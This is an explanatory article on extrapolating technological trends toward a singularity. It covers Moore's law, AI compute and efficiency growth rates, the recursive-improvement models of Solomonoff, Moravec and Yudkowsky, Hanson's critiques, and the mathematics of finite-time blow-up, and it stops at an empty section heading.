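# Extrapolating technological trends to a singularity

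## Technology trends and the word singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, especially machine intelligence, improves so fast that past experience no longer helps people predict it. The idea grew out of trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster measures how a quantity has grown, assumes the pattern will continue, and calculates the quantity's value at a later date. Forecasters have usually used computing power because its growth has been unusually long and steady. People who expect a singularity also assume that growth will speed up once machines can do research as well as skilled humans, because the machines will then be improving the technology they run on.

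### Reading a trend

The standard example is Moore's law. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a leading chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years. Writers have since applied the name to related quantities, and the doubling time varies with the quantity. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) takes the law to mean that computing power doubles every 1.5 years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth in computation per dollar over six decades at about 1.5 times a year, or a doubling every 20 or 21 months. After sixty years at that rate, a dollar buys roughly 37 billion times as much computation.

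Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by about a thousand and twenty by about a million, so on an ordinary graph the curve seems to stay flat for decades and then shoot upwards, even though its percentage growth rate never changes. Forecasters therefore plot it on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000). On this scale, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope shows the growth rate, and forecasters extrapolate by extending the line.

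Extrapolating a trend gives a date only if the forecaster also knows what level the technology must reach. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described an example in *Technological Singularity* (1993). At a workshop in 1992, some participants thought that the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's computing power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, in which case the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 1.5 years, a thousandfold gap closes in about 15 years, around 2007, and a ten-billionfold gap in about 50, around 2042. These dates are for hardware only, and Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software.

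### Three growth curves

Exponential growth is fast, but its percentage rate never rises. To describe growth that does accelerate in this sense, modellers use a slightly more general equation. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from this one:

dA/dt = k × A^p

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is its rate of increase, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent p determines how strongly growth depends on the current level. At p = 0 the level makes no difference, and the technology gains the same amount every year. At p = 1 the yearly gain is proportional to the level, which produces exponential growth. Above 1, doubling the level more than doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate keeps rising and growth is hyperbolic.

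In the table all three curves start at 1 and reach 2 in year 10. The hyperbolic column uses p = 2.

| Year | Linear (p = 0) | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbolic (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.99 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | infinite |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | no value |

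The hyperbolic column follows the formula A = 1/(1 − t/20), where t is the year. The entry at t = 20 is infinite because the formula divides by zero there. The value first doubles after ten years, then after another five, then after another two and a half.

For the first ten years the hyperbolic curve is the lowest of the three. An observer in year 10 with a decade of slightly noisy measurements would struggle to tell the curves apart, yet their values for year 20 are 3, 4 and infinity. A good fit to past data is therefore weak evidence about which kind of growth is under way, and forecasters also need some account of what causes the growth.

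### How fast the inputs to AI are growing

The trends that matter most to the present debate concern chips, training computation and the efficiency of AI software. In January 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such figures, estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. That is a doubling every seven months, with a 90% confidence interval of six to eight months. Epoch counted every chip in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the quarterly totals.

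By November the figure had changed, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of nine months, or growth of 2.5 times a year. Quarterly sales of computing power grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT and GPT-4, and have grown at about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A single trend line from 2022 onwards averages the surge with the slower growth that followed. The interval of six to eight months accounted for the scatter of the data around that line, but it assumed a constant growth rate. Epoch AI also sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, though it is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

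Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports growth of 4.1 times a year for the most notable models since 2010 and attributes it mainly to larger machines, some with more than 100,000 chips and the power demand of a medium-sized city. Cheaper computation explains a smaller part. According to Epoch AI, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023, close to the long-run rate, while the cost of training has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year. Multiplying 1.49 by 3.5 gives growth of 5.2 times a year, so by this rough estimate, most of the increase in computation comes from higher spending.

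The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calculates that if training computation kept growing fivefold each year until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times today's computation. If costs also kept rising 3.5-fold each year, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost more than $50 billion in five years, about 500 times as much.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. If a new method matches last year's score with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. One widely used estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the computation required for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. Efficiency therefore grew by a factor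 of about 2.7 a year, which other authors round to three. The 95% interval for the halving time, 4.5 to 14.3 months, corresponds to yearly factors of 1.8 to 6.3.

Ho has since given a higher estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), his best guess is ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. This covers all of training, including the later stages that turn a raw language model into a reasoning system, whereas the 2024 estimate covered only the initial training. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses an older, lower rate of one doubling every 16 months, about 1.7 times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60 times.

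The estimates vary widely because developers often keep their training computation secret and new models soon reach the top of any benchmark, so few tests can show a long trend. Some estimates therefore rest on a handful of models, and Ho mentions one of a 30,000-fold gain in efficiency per year. He also doubts that the figures measure what the name suggests. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. A tenfold gain each year would make the later model about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks that better training data accounts for much of the gain.

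Another part of the gain may depend on scale. In one experiment that Ho discusses, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If such results hold for larger models, some of the gain attributed to algorithms comes from rising computation and would slow if computation grew more slowly.

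Forecasters often multiply hardware and software gains into one quantity, effective compute. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that it grows about tenfold a year and calls this conservative. Epoch AI puts growth in training computation alone at fivefold a year. Combined with a threefold annual gain in software efficiency, that makes effective compute grow 15-fold a year; with a tenfold gain, it grows 50-fold. After five years, forecasts based on these last two rates differ by a factor of about 400.

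Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score that, unlike these rates, measures what AI systems can do. The best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, while inputs have grown exponentially. Whether this counts as linear progress depends on how much capability a point represents, and a point doesn't correspond to a natural unit such as a dollar or an hour of work.

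### What people mean by a singularity

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good made the oldest detailed version of the argument, though he did not use the word "singularity." He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

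His date was wrong, and "unquestionably" is stronger than his premises allow. A machine may be able to design a better one, but his premises don't establish how much better it will be or how long the work will take. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make the objection more precise, arguing that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds back self-improvement.

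Vinge's essay uses the word singularity in a different sense, for a point where "our old models must be discarded". He quotes Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of progress approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, and he tied the word instead to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. His claim is about the limits of human foresight, and he illustrated it with science-fiction writers, who increasingly felt an opaque wall across the future they were trying to describe. Although he expected extrapolation to fail after the singularity, he used it to estimate the date, concluding from the steady growth of hardware that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

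In mathematics, a singularity of this kind is a date at which a model gives an infinite value, such as year 20 in the table. Hutter uses this sense, defining a singularity as infinite change in an observable quantity in finite time, and reserves "intelligence explosion" for a rapid rise far beyond the human level. Cunningham and colleagues, however, define an intelligence explosion as AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time, so a writer who rejects an "intelligence explosion" in their sense may still expect one in Good's.

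These ideas can hold separately. Machines could improve their successors a thousandfold and then level off, which would be an explosion in Good's sense without anything becoming infinite. Human foresight could fail, as Vinge expected, once a single machine was somewhat cleverer than any person. An equation can also reach infinity on a definite date without describing machines.

Ord writes that he is not sure whether anyone working in the field believes that capability will actually become infinite, and that modellers typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before that point. A population in a new habitat may grow exponentially for a long time while crowding has almost no effect, until crowding dominates and the growth curve flattens into an S shape. Hyperbolic growth could reach a limit in the same way. Hutter expects the laws of physics to rule out a strict infinity, but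 adds that today's computers are so far from the physical limits that the change on the way there could still be enormous.

A model can be useful even if it fails before the date when it predicts an infinite value. The hyperbolic curve in the table rises a hundredfold between year 10 and year 19.9. If a real technology followed the curve that far and then levelled off, the equation would have correctly described almost everything that mattered before year 20, despite being wrong about year 20 itself. Ord compares that date to singularities in physics, which physicists often treat as marking where a theory no longer applies because something it leaves out becomes important.

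### Who does the research

People used growing resources to produce all of the trends described above. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, on top of the rising spending on chips. Anyone who extends these trends is assuming, usually without saying so, that the hiring and spending will continue too. Vinge saw that the hardware trend depended on research effort. He wrote that if machine intelligence proved impossible, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvement.

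Human-level machine intelligence means machines that can do the intellectual work of skilled humans, including research, at least as well and as cheaply. With such machines, the number of researchers would depend on how much computation is available and how efficiently the software uses it, rather than on how many people a company can hire and train. Research improves both of those quantities, which would create a feedback loop. No past trend contains this loop at full strength, so forecasters cannot predict its effect by extending past trends. They have to work out whether each improvement adds enough research capacity to overcome the greater difficulty of the next one and, if it does, what eventually stops the acceleration.

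## Computers that speed up their own improvement

The simplest account of this feedback loop involves only how fast the machines run, not how clever they are. Suppose that human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Programs with the same abilities then take over the engineers' work, running on the computers they are improving. Their first doubling also takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so they do the next two years' worth of thinking in one year, doubling their speed again, and the following two years' worth in six months.

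| Doubling | Thinking needed | Calendar time | Time since the start | Speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 4 |
| 3rd | 2 years | 6 months | 3.5 years | 8 |
| 4th | 2 years | 3 months | 3.75 years | 16 |
| 10th | 2 years | 34 hours | 4 years less 34 hours | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 years | 2 minutes | 4 years less 2 minutes | about 1 million |

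The calendar times of 2, 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on add up to four years, so the programs would complete infinitely many doublings by the end of the fourth year. This is the result if they move to faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If their speed rises continuously instead, it follows a hyperbolic curve with p = 2 and becomes infinite after about 2.9 years.

The calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking, with no time spent waiting for experiments to finish or factories to open. It also assumes that thinking speeds up in exact proportion to computer speed, and that every doubling of that speed requires the same amount of thought.

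The result is sensitive to how much thought each doubling takes. If each doubling took 50% more thought than the one before, it would take only a quarter less calendar time, and the series would add up to eight years. If each took twice as much thought as the one before, the extra work would cancel the extra speed. Doublings would keep arriving every two years, as they did when humans did the research, and the series would have no finite sum.

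### Yudkowsky's series and Solomonoff's equations

Hutter quotes the two-year version from "Staring into the Singularity", a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky rewords Moore's law step by step until it becomes "Computing speed doubles every two subjective years of work", where subjective years are years as the researchers experience them. Hutter remarks that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

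Past data cannot settle whether progress in computer speed should be measured in calendar time or in the time researchers experience. Yudkowsky (2008) later pointed out in *Sustained Strong Recursion* that the two have always matched because human brains run at a constant speed. He preferred to use researchers' time because their work, rather than the passage of calendar time, makes computers faster.

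Yudkowsky also offered dates. The blog post *eliezer s yudkowsky and singularity* reproduces a passage in which he arrived at 2021 from the computing speeds of the day, the doubling time and an estimate of the brain's processing power. In another passage from the essay, which the economist Robin Hanson quoted in a mailing-list debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he estimated that computers would reach human equivalence around 2035. Neither date comes from the series, which begins only when human-level machines exist.

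Hutter calls the underlying argument "Solomonoff's law", because Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had put a similar loop into equations eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay. Ray Solomonoff worked on the theory of how machines can learn general rules from data. His loop runs through the number of researchers, whereas Yudkowsky's runs through their speed. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, counting humans and machines together, and set the human community at 1. He wrote x for the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and R for the yearly spending on artificial scientists. At R = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. Two equations link these quantities:

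dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

According to the first equation, the community grows by whatever the year's money buys. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing power per dollar proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community of constant size 1 halves the cost of computing every four years. A community twice as large halves it every two. Combining the equations gives:

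dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The c² term makes growth hyperbolic once the artificial scientists greatly outnumber the human ones, so c reaches infinity at a finite date for any positive rate of spending. Solomonoff gave the wait as 4.62 years at R = 1, 11.11 years at R = 0.1 and 21.51 years at R = 0.01. An exact solution gives waits about a tenth of a year shorter. Spending a hundred times less makes the wait less than five times as long, since falling prices soon make up for a small budget.

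Solomonoff used hardware prices to estimate a calendar date. He guessed that in 1985 hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million. Ten thousand such machines, which he thought were enough to match the world's creative computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion. If costs halve every four years, they fall a thousandfold in 40 years, so the same machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Starting from that year, spending $10 million a year corresponds to R = 0.1, and his equations reach infinity about 11 years later, in 2036.

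Like Ord, Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations broke down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. He thought the model's weakest assumption was that cost would keep falling, which had so far depended on radically new technologies, first vacuum tubes, then transistors, then integrated circuits. For technologies that nobody had yet discovered, he said, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past."

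Computing costs fell much faster than Solomonoff assumed. *From AGI to ASI* gives a long-run rate of 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, at which costs fall a thousandfold in 17 years. At that rate, Solomonoff's figures imply that ten thousand brain-equivalent machines would have cost $100 million by about 2002. In an afterthought he admitted that he might have underestimated the hardware cost of a brain by a factor of 3 to 10, but a factor of 10 moves the date only to about 2008. No community of artificial computer scientists existed in either year, because nobody had the software. Solomonoff had foreseen that possibility. He considered a general theory of problem solving the most critical bottleneck and allowed 1 to 50 years for it.

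### Moravec's equations

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky both took the pace of improvement from Moore's law. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (1999) tried to derive Moore's law from the growth of knowledge. He wrote W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed and memory of computers, and chose units that made all the constants disappear. He first assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor, which gives V = exp(W). Later he tried weaker links between the two. The table shows the results.

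| Computing power | Growth of knowledge | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | dW/dt = 1 (humans alone) | V = exp(t), ordinary exponential growth |
| V = exp(W) | dW/dt = V (computers alone) | V = −1/t, infinite at t = 0 |
| V = exp(W) | dW/dt = 1 + V (both together) | V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), infinite at t = 0 |
| V = W | dW/dt = 1 + V | exponential growth |
| V = W² | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = tan²(t), infinite at t = π/2 |

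In the top row, humans working at a steady pace add the same amount of knowledge every year, and computing power grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, and the result is a singularity. Moravec thought the most realistic model was one in which humans keep contributing at a steady rate of 1, while the computers' contribution, V, starts near zero and gradually overtakes theirs.

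The formula for that mixed case also shows how little warning there would be. Computing power becomes infinite one doubling time after the computers' contribution equals the humans', where the doubling time is the one that humans alone would achieve. If that is two years, then 20 years before the infinity the computers add one unit of knowledge for every 1,023 that humans add, and progress is 0.1% faster than it would be without them. Six years before, it is 14% faster. Decades of ordinary Moore's law are therefore compatible with this model but are not evidence for it.

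Moravec conceded that V = exp(W) is "surely too optimistic". He had been thinking of independent inventions whose effects multiply. One might be a sorting method that gives the same result with half the computation, another a processor design that gets twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a third a circuit technique that packs twice as many gates into the same space. Together they would make a computer eight times as powerful. But new ideas often make older ones obsolete or dilute their effect, and searching through a growing stock of knowledge may take more and more computation.

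Moravec therefore weakened the link between knowledge (W) and computing power (V). If V = exp(√W), each doubling of computing power takes more new knowledge than the last, but the equations still produce a singularity, even if the square root is replaced with a fourth root. If computing power is only proportional to knowledge (V = W), growth is exponential and there is no singularity, but V = W² does produce one. He got the square by assuming that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge.

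Moravec found the cases between V = W and V = W² hard to solve. But if V = W^p, knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time for any p above 1, because the steady human contribution soon becomes negligible. A singularity therefore requires much less than Moravec originally assumed. Computing power only has to rise slightly more than in proportion to knowledge.

That makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Moravec varied only the effect of knowledge on computing power. He kept the assumption that twice the computing power produces new knowledge twice as fast. If the pace of discovery instead grows with the square root of computing power, so that doubling it takes four times the computing power, then V = W² yields plain exponential growth.

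Some curves also outgrow every exponential but remain finite on every date. Suppose that each computer's power is proportional to knowledge, and that people spend more and more on computers, so the number of computers rises exponentially. Growth is then double exponential: the exponent grows exponentially, and the line on a logarithmic scale keeps bending upwards. According to Hutter, Ray Kurzweil, whose books popularised the singularity, is a master of producing exponential, double exponential and singular plots. Hutter also cites a warning from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber about how data are selected for such plots.

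### Faster minds and smarter minds

None of these equations contains a term for intelligence. They describe what Hutter calls a speed explosion, a rapid increase in computational resources, which he distinguishes from the intelligence explosion Good had in mind. Hutter classes Yudkowsky's series as a speed explosion and credits the philosopher David Chalmers with a scenario that combines the two. Chalmers did not define intelligence, but argued that many mental capacities go along with it and that these might explode. Hutter mostly agrees, but he thinks this leaves open what anyone would observe.

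Hutter imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If faster hardware speeds up the programs and their surroundings equally, the inhabitants cannot tell, because their clocks, conversations and experiments speed up along with their thoughts. They would notice a difference only if they could observe the physical world, where events would seem to slow down. If their speed rose hyperbolically, the outside world would eventually seem to stop, and they would live through an infinite future in a finite amount of outside time. The humans outside could record what the programs did and study it in slow motion, falling further and further behind, until their recorders could no longer keep up. Hutter suspects that by then the activity would look like random noise, the way well-compressed data does. Speed could thus become infinite without anyone inside or outside the simulation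 seeing an explosion of intelligence.

The case more relevant to research is when the programs speed up but their surroundings do not. In Hutter's analysis, they can then think longer about each observation, which should improve their decisions. But they also receive less information per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to what thinking can extract from it. A chemist who thinks a thousand times faster than a human would experience a one-day reaction as a wait of nearly three years. The four-year series does not account for such waits. Yudkowsky avoided them in his 2008 model by assuming that sensors and robotic hands speed up along with the researchers. He added that if sensors and hands were the scarce resource, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips'.

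Even unlimited computing speed may produce only limited skill. A computer that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly cannot play better by running faster. Chess also has a limit at perfect play, but no practical computer can search far enough to find it, so faster machines can still improve. Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, found that chess hardware and algorithms improved exponentially over more than 30 years, while the programs' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose almost linearly.

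The chess record is good evidence that exponential inputs need not produce exponential skill, but that conclusion depends on the scale used to measure skill. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score 64%, or about 1.8 times the opponent's score. Each further 100 points multiplies that ratio by 1.8, so a steady rise in rating is also an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Hutter describes the same difficulty with measuring intelligence. If a program's intelligence, I, climbs steadily towards a maximum of 1, rescaling it as 1/(1 − I) makes it go to infinity, although the program has hardly changed.

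Yudkowsky instead concludes from this distinction that a model of speed alone leaves out the most powerful part of the process. A chimpanzee has about a quarter of a human's brain volume, he notes, but it cannot do in four years what a human does in one. If machines became better thinkers as well as faster ones, the calculation based on speed would understate the change. That is possible, but neither Solomonoff's equations nor Yudkowsky's give a rate at which better thinking would produce still better thinking. Quality of thought also has no measured trend comparable to that of computer speed, so it cannot be extrapolated in the same way.

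### What faster computers do for chip designers

Damien Sullivan pointed out in the 1998 debate that engineers already use existing chips to lay out and simulate faster ones, which then help with the next design. He doubted that anyone could build current chips without their predecessors, at least within two years. If this loop has been running for decades while Moore's law has stayed exponential, computers that help with their own improvement do not automatically cause an explosion.

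In the 2008 essay, Yudkowsky answered that this loop is too weak to count. He compared it to a person's savings. Someone who buys a single bond earns a little extra every year, but the extra income does not lead to more investment. Someone who invests half of everything they receive has a real feedback loop. A simple test is whether giving the person an unexpected $10,000 makes their later income grow faster.

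Yudkowsky applied the same test to Intel, then the leading chip maker. He imagined its engineers in 2008 working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could use the speed without learning how the machines worked. If computer speed limited their research, the old machines would slow it drastically and the new ones would speed it up enormously. He guessed that the doubling time would change only from 18 months to perhaps 19 with the old machines or 17 with the new ones. He thought that Intel spent far more on salaries and factories than on computers for its engineers, and that computing power was not what held them back.

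He then changed the scenario so that the engineers are software running on the chips they design, and somebody gives them chips from six doublings in the future. The only difference they notice is that the planets move more slowly across the sky. To an outside observer, their research goes 64 times as fast.

The comparison shows why using computers differs from being one, but the part about Intel is a guess by Yudkowsky, who said that he did not work there and invited corrections. One commenter replied that engineers could not simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware and that each new manufacturing process depended on better simulations. Yudkowsky answered that a cluster of old machines would be enough to check a design, but conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a problem. Both could be partly right, since some minimum of computing power may be necessary even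 if more would save little time. The thought experiment concerns the effect of extra speed, which no one in the exchange had measured.

Yudkowsky also used the model to examine a halt in progress. If human engineers would have made no progress from 2020 until a breakthrough in 2030, researchers running on chips would also be stuck for ten years, but ten years of their own time. If they were already running a thousand times faster than humans, people outside would see a pause of less than four days. In the model, a difficult problem would not necessarily stop the acceleration, provided that thought alone can solve it and the researchers are fast enough when they reach it.

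### Hanson's objections

In 1998 Hanson organised *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, which produced the fullest early criticism. He invited 34 people, among them Good, Moravec and Yudkowsky, to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists.

Vinge had based his expectation of runaway progress on simulation. He argued that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, while humans try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster than humans would bring a comparable break with the human past. Hanson took this to mean that the rate of progress rises with processor speed, and he offered two historical counterexamples. Progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years,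 though the processors, human brains, ran no faster. Over the last century, computers had become vastly faster without much increase in the rate of progress. Hal Finney, another participant, replied that many factors influence progress and that computers might still have been too weak to contribute much. In Moravec's mixed case, the computers' effect stays invisible until shortly before it dominates, which supports Finney's second point.

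Hanson described the recursive version of Moore's law as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In his reading, it required the doubling time to shorten in proportion to the thinking devoted to computer research. But the number of people doing that research had grown over half a century without the doubling time shortening in this way. He doubted that doubling their number in the following year would halve the doubling time, or that adding many researchers in 1700 could have sped up the development of computers.

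Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage to illustrate positive feedback, not to make a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified an endless 18-month doubling time, or the assumption that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as humans. He still considered the scenario pessimistic, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and improvements in intelligence. He withdrew the four-year timetable but kept the claim that once technology can raise the speed or quality of thought, the human record no longer shows how fast progress will go. Sullivan accepted that computers would take over more of the thinking in chip design, but asked why the result should be explosive rather than exponential. Ten years later, commenting on the Intel essay, Hanson similarly argued that factors can reinforce one another in a loop without making growth accelerate, and that Yudkowsky's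 model omitted elements found in even the simplest standard growth models.

Hanson's evidence about research staff most seriously challenges Solomonoff's model, because its artificial scientists speed up progress through their numbers alone. Solomonoff assumed that doubling the community halves the time needed for each improvement. He suspected that this was too cautious, since the parts of one large machine could share ideas much more fully than human colleagues can. Hanson's evidence suggests that the gain from extra people is far smaller, at least among human researchers.

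Yudkowsky's version is less vulnerable to evidence about hiring because it relies on faster researchers rather than more of them. He agreed that adding researchers is a poor substitute for giving them more time, writing that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred do in a hundred years. Extra people get in one another's way, and some steps have to wait for others. A team that runs a hundred times faster keeps its size and its order of work, and it gets through a century of its own time in a year. Evidence about hiring does bear on the assumption that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If research teams have had to grow merely to keep Moore's law steady, each doubling has needed more thought than the last.

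## When accelerating growth reaches infinity and when it does not

If each doubling of a technology takes more work than the last, faster and more numerous machine researchers may or may not make up the difference. The growth exponent p in the equation dA/dt = k × A^p describes the net effect. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. At p = 2 it takes half as long, as in Yudkowsky's series. In the variant where each doubling needs 50% more thought than the last but takes a quarter less calendar time, p is about 1.4. If each doubling needs twice as much thought as the last, p is 1.

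### The growth exponent

The table shows what happens to a technology that starts out growing at a rate of 10% a year.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Type of growth | Time until infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | linear | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | quadratic | never |
| 1 | the same | exponential | never |
| 1.01 | 0.99 times | hyperbolic | 1,000 years |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times | hyperbolic | 100 years |
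| 1.5 | 0.71 times | hyperbolic | 20 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | hyperbolic | 10 years |

When p is below 1, the percentage growth rate of A keeps falling, although A still eventually passes every finite level. When p is above 1, A reaches infinity after a time of 1/((p − 1) × g), where g is the initial growth rate. The date therefore depends heavily on p when p is close to 1. A forecaster who estimates p as 1.1, with an error of 0.1 either way, cannot tell whether A will reach infinity in 50 years or never.

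*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with p = 1.39 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, both values from a working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues. Each doubling then takes 0.76 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 19 months. The first nine take 17 of those months, and the twentieth would have to take about 19 hours.

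These figures are meant as illustrations, not forecasts. In an example where p is uncertain, it exceeds 1 with a probability of 74%. If it does, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait exceeds five years and a 7% chance that it exceeds ten. The average wait is infinite because values of p barely above 1 produce extremely long waits.

An earlier paper, *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020), uses such a model to calculate a date. It assumes that processor performance doubles every 18 months and that the human brain was a hundred times as powerful as the computers of 2019, so computers would close the gap in ten years. Machines would then do the engineering, with p = 2, and the model would reach infinity 2.2 years later, around 2030. A tenfold error in the estimated gap would move the date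 by only five years. The choice of p matters more, since with p = 1.1 and the same starting pace, the final stage would last almost 22 years instead of 2.2. Kendiukhov treated his date as a lower bound, partly because intelligence might affect progress less than he had assumed.

He also showed that a technology can reach infinity even if its engineers become no more intelligent. Suppose that AI and economic output each grow at a percentage rate proportional to the level of the other. If either stayed constant, the other would grow exponentially. When both grow, each raises the other's growth rate, and the pair behaves like a single quantity with p = 2.

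### A test that works for any growth law

Economists often use a power of A because it is convenient, but nothing guarantees that real returns follow one. Ord therefore replaces it with an unspecified function:

dA/dt = f(A)

If A is growing by five units a year, the next unit takes about a fifth of a year. In general, each small gain takes 1/f(A) times the size of the gain. Adding up these times from the starting level, A₀, gives the wait until infinity:

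t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

If the integral is finite, A reaches a finite-time singularity on date t*; otherwise, A never becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this test the Osgood condition. The growth rate f(A) must also stay above zero as A rises, or the technology would stall.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of dA/dt = 0.5 × A² per year. The time it takes to reach infinity is the integral of 2/A² from 1 to infinity, which is two years. The formula for the curve is A = 1/(1 − t/2).

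If dA/dt = k × A × log A, the percentage growth rate is k × log A, which rises with A, so growth is super-exponential. But each doubling of A adds only a fixed amount to the growth rate, so the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. That series has no finite sum, because 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, and the eight after those, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so A does not reach infinity in finite time.

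The percentage growth rate of A is also the speed at which log A increases. The equation therefore makes log A grow in proportion to itself, so log A grows exponentially and A grows double exponentially. If log A doubles every year, A squares every year. Starting from 2, it reaches 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and 4.3 billion in the first five years. In year 10 it has 309 digits but is still finite.

The equation dA/dt = A log A lies very close to the boundary between growth that reaches infinity in finite time and growth that does not. Multiplying the right-hand side by log(log A) gives triple exponential growth, and another logarithm gives quadruple, all without a singularity. But if the last factor in any of these products is raised to a power even slightly above 1, the integral of 1/f(A) becomes finite, where f(A) is the right-hand side, and A reaches infinity in finite time. With f(A) = A × (log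 A)², for instance, log A grows hyperbolically, so both log A and A reach infinity. Kendiukhov had already stated the integral test and the A log A case in 2020, and gave any power of A above 1 as enough for a singularity. Ord's series of logarithms shows that f(A) can grow much more slowly than that and still produce one.

Ord thinks that A log A could occur in practice. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity rises slowly as the community grows, in proportion to log A. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. He later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same formula for the same reason, and had doubted that a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. Ord concedes that the range of functions between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, and that duplicated work or rising difficulty could easily push a real system out of it.

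A rising growth rate does not by itself imply a singularity. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, the capability would be about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 81 million times after two, but it would never become infinite. For that to happen, the growth rate would have to rise faster and faster, and no measurement over a limited period can show that it will.

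### Improvements that arrive in steps

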